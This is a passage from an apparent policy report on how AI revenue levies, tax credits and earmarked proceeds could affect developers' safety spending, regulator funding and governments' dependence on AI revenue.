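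Many proposed levies exempt small companies, which could help them catch up with the leader. In this model, when safety is costly, narrowing the gap between a weaker developer and the leader makes both cut corners on safety. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors has a similar result, because the leader has less room for safety when its lead is small. But a levy without an exemption would put weaker developers further behind, and the experiment suggests that this might lead them to take more risks.

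A government could exempt computing power used for safety research, but it would have to tell safety research from other work. Developers train models on human feedback partly to stop them from giving dangerous answers and partly to make them more useful. An exemption would encourage developers to describe as much training as possible as safety work.

### What developers spend on safety

No leading developer publishes a regular, comparable figure for its safety spending. Anthropic reports in its accounts what it spends on computing for research but doesn't separate out safety. No one has measured how a levy changes a developer's safety spending. The available evidence consists of estimates and indirect signs.

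In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put developers' spending on capability at tens to hundreds of times their spending on safety. Safety would receive almost 5 percent of the combined spending at 20 times, and about 0.5 percent at 200 times. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

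*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of the companies' published research that concerns safety. Its author warns that this may be a poor guide to what matters, the share of their resources that the companies spend on safety. A company can publish a lot of safety research because it is good for its reputation, or keep important work secret.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades safety practices such as risk assessment and transparency. Anthropic ranked first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, whose chief executive proposed the European content levy, came last. The grades don't measure spending, but they suggest that money isn't the main obstacle to better safety practices at the largest companies, since Meta earns far more than Anthropic and ranked lower.

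In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team and both leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars at the time but chose to use its chips for other things.

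Competition has also loosened formal commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it didn't yet know how to make it safe. This supports the idea that the prize matters more than cash, though a single policy change has many causes.

### Tax credits for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit for safety and security research in March 2025. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with exceptions for security) and maintain a publicly available policy on how it manages risks. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios (2025) reported that the group lobbied Republicans to include the credit in that year's large tax and spending bill. It was not in the final law.

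Because the credit requires spending to rise, a small increase could earn a large credit. Suppose a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $101 million in a year. If the credit covers all its safety research, the company receives $25.25 million for spending an extra $1 million. If the credit covers only the increase, the company receives $250,000. In either case, a company that doubled its safety spending for one especially risky model could lose the credit the next year when spending returned to normal, so it would gain more from the credit by increasing spending slowly every year.

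The proposed credit isn't refundable, so it wouldn't help a company that owes no tax. At present it would help Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not loss-making developers such as Anthropic. The government could instead let developers subtract the credit from a revenue levy. A developer that owed $30 million under the levy and spent $60 million on safety would then owe only $15 million, which would give it a reason to protect its safety budget.

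The list of qualifying research includes alignment with human values and protection against attacks, but also governance, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. Much of that is ordinary product development, so the state could end up paying for work that companies would have done anyway.

Other tax breaks could also weaken the incentive. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to update a computer-related rule in the general credit for research and development, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) largely supports the request. If that credit covered 10 percent of the cost of research on stronger models, a dollar of safety research would still be cheaper at 75 cents, but a dollar of research on stronger models would cost 90 cents instead of a dollar.

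Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable, an advantage they consider important when American politicians fear losing to China. They would also reward consumers for buying secure AI products and take back tax breaks from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

More safety research might still improve safety less than expected. When Gan raises every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, developers respond by raising the share they put into stronger models from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

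### Spending the proceeds on oversight

A government can also use levy money to pay for safety work. Faivre and Cen report that for 2026 the US Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The institute has requested $73 million for 2027. In nine months, a 3 percent levy on Anthropic alone would have raised about 100 times the center's $10 million maximum.

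Faivre and Cen compare such a levy with the fees tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. A dedicated fee gives the regulator a steadier income than annual budget votes do. Casar's token tax bill would not provide AI regulators with such an income, since AI oversight is not among the purposes Leddy lists for the revenue.

A levy can also reward safety directly. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for developers whose models do well on public safety tests. They warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk, so a government would have to keep changing the tests. That would require expert staff, and a levy could pay for them.

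### Governments that rely on AI revenue

A regulator's independence may suffer if the government needs the industry's money. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered the tobacco company Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next payment to the states under the 1998 tobacco settlement. Many state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

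AI revenue is far too small today for a levy on it to make the US government reluctant to restrict developers. A 3 percent levy on $100 billion of sales would raise $3 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of federal revenue. The danger would grow if AI replaced much of the labour that governments now tax. If AI levies raised $1 trillion a year and one developer paid 30 percent of it, ordering that developer to withdraw its models for three months would cost the Treasury $75 billion. Officials would know this when they decided whether the models were safe. A small country that hosted one large developer could become this dependent much sooner, and the developer could threaten to move to a country with laxer rules.

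Irwin and colleagues worry about a broader kind of dependence, in which a future government funded by AI taxes, like a state funded by oil, needs its citizens' work less and so has less reason to serve them. They are wrong that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and a country with strong institutions can avoid the problem, as Norway has. But the incentive they describe is real, and their own token tax would add to it. They propose passing the tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

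How a government saves the money also affects how easily it can act against a dangerous model. Norway's oil fund invests abroad and pays out slowly, so a sudden stop in oil production would not immediately force the country to close hospitals. A government that saved its AI revenue in the same way could order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model without immediately facing a budget shortfall. A fund that mainly held AI developers' shares would protect the government much less, because those shares would probably fall as soon as it gave the order.
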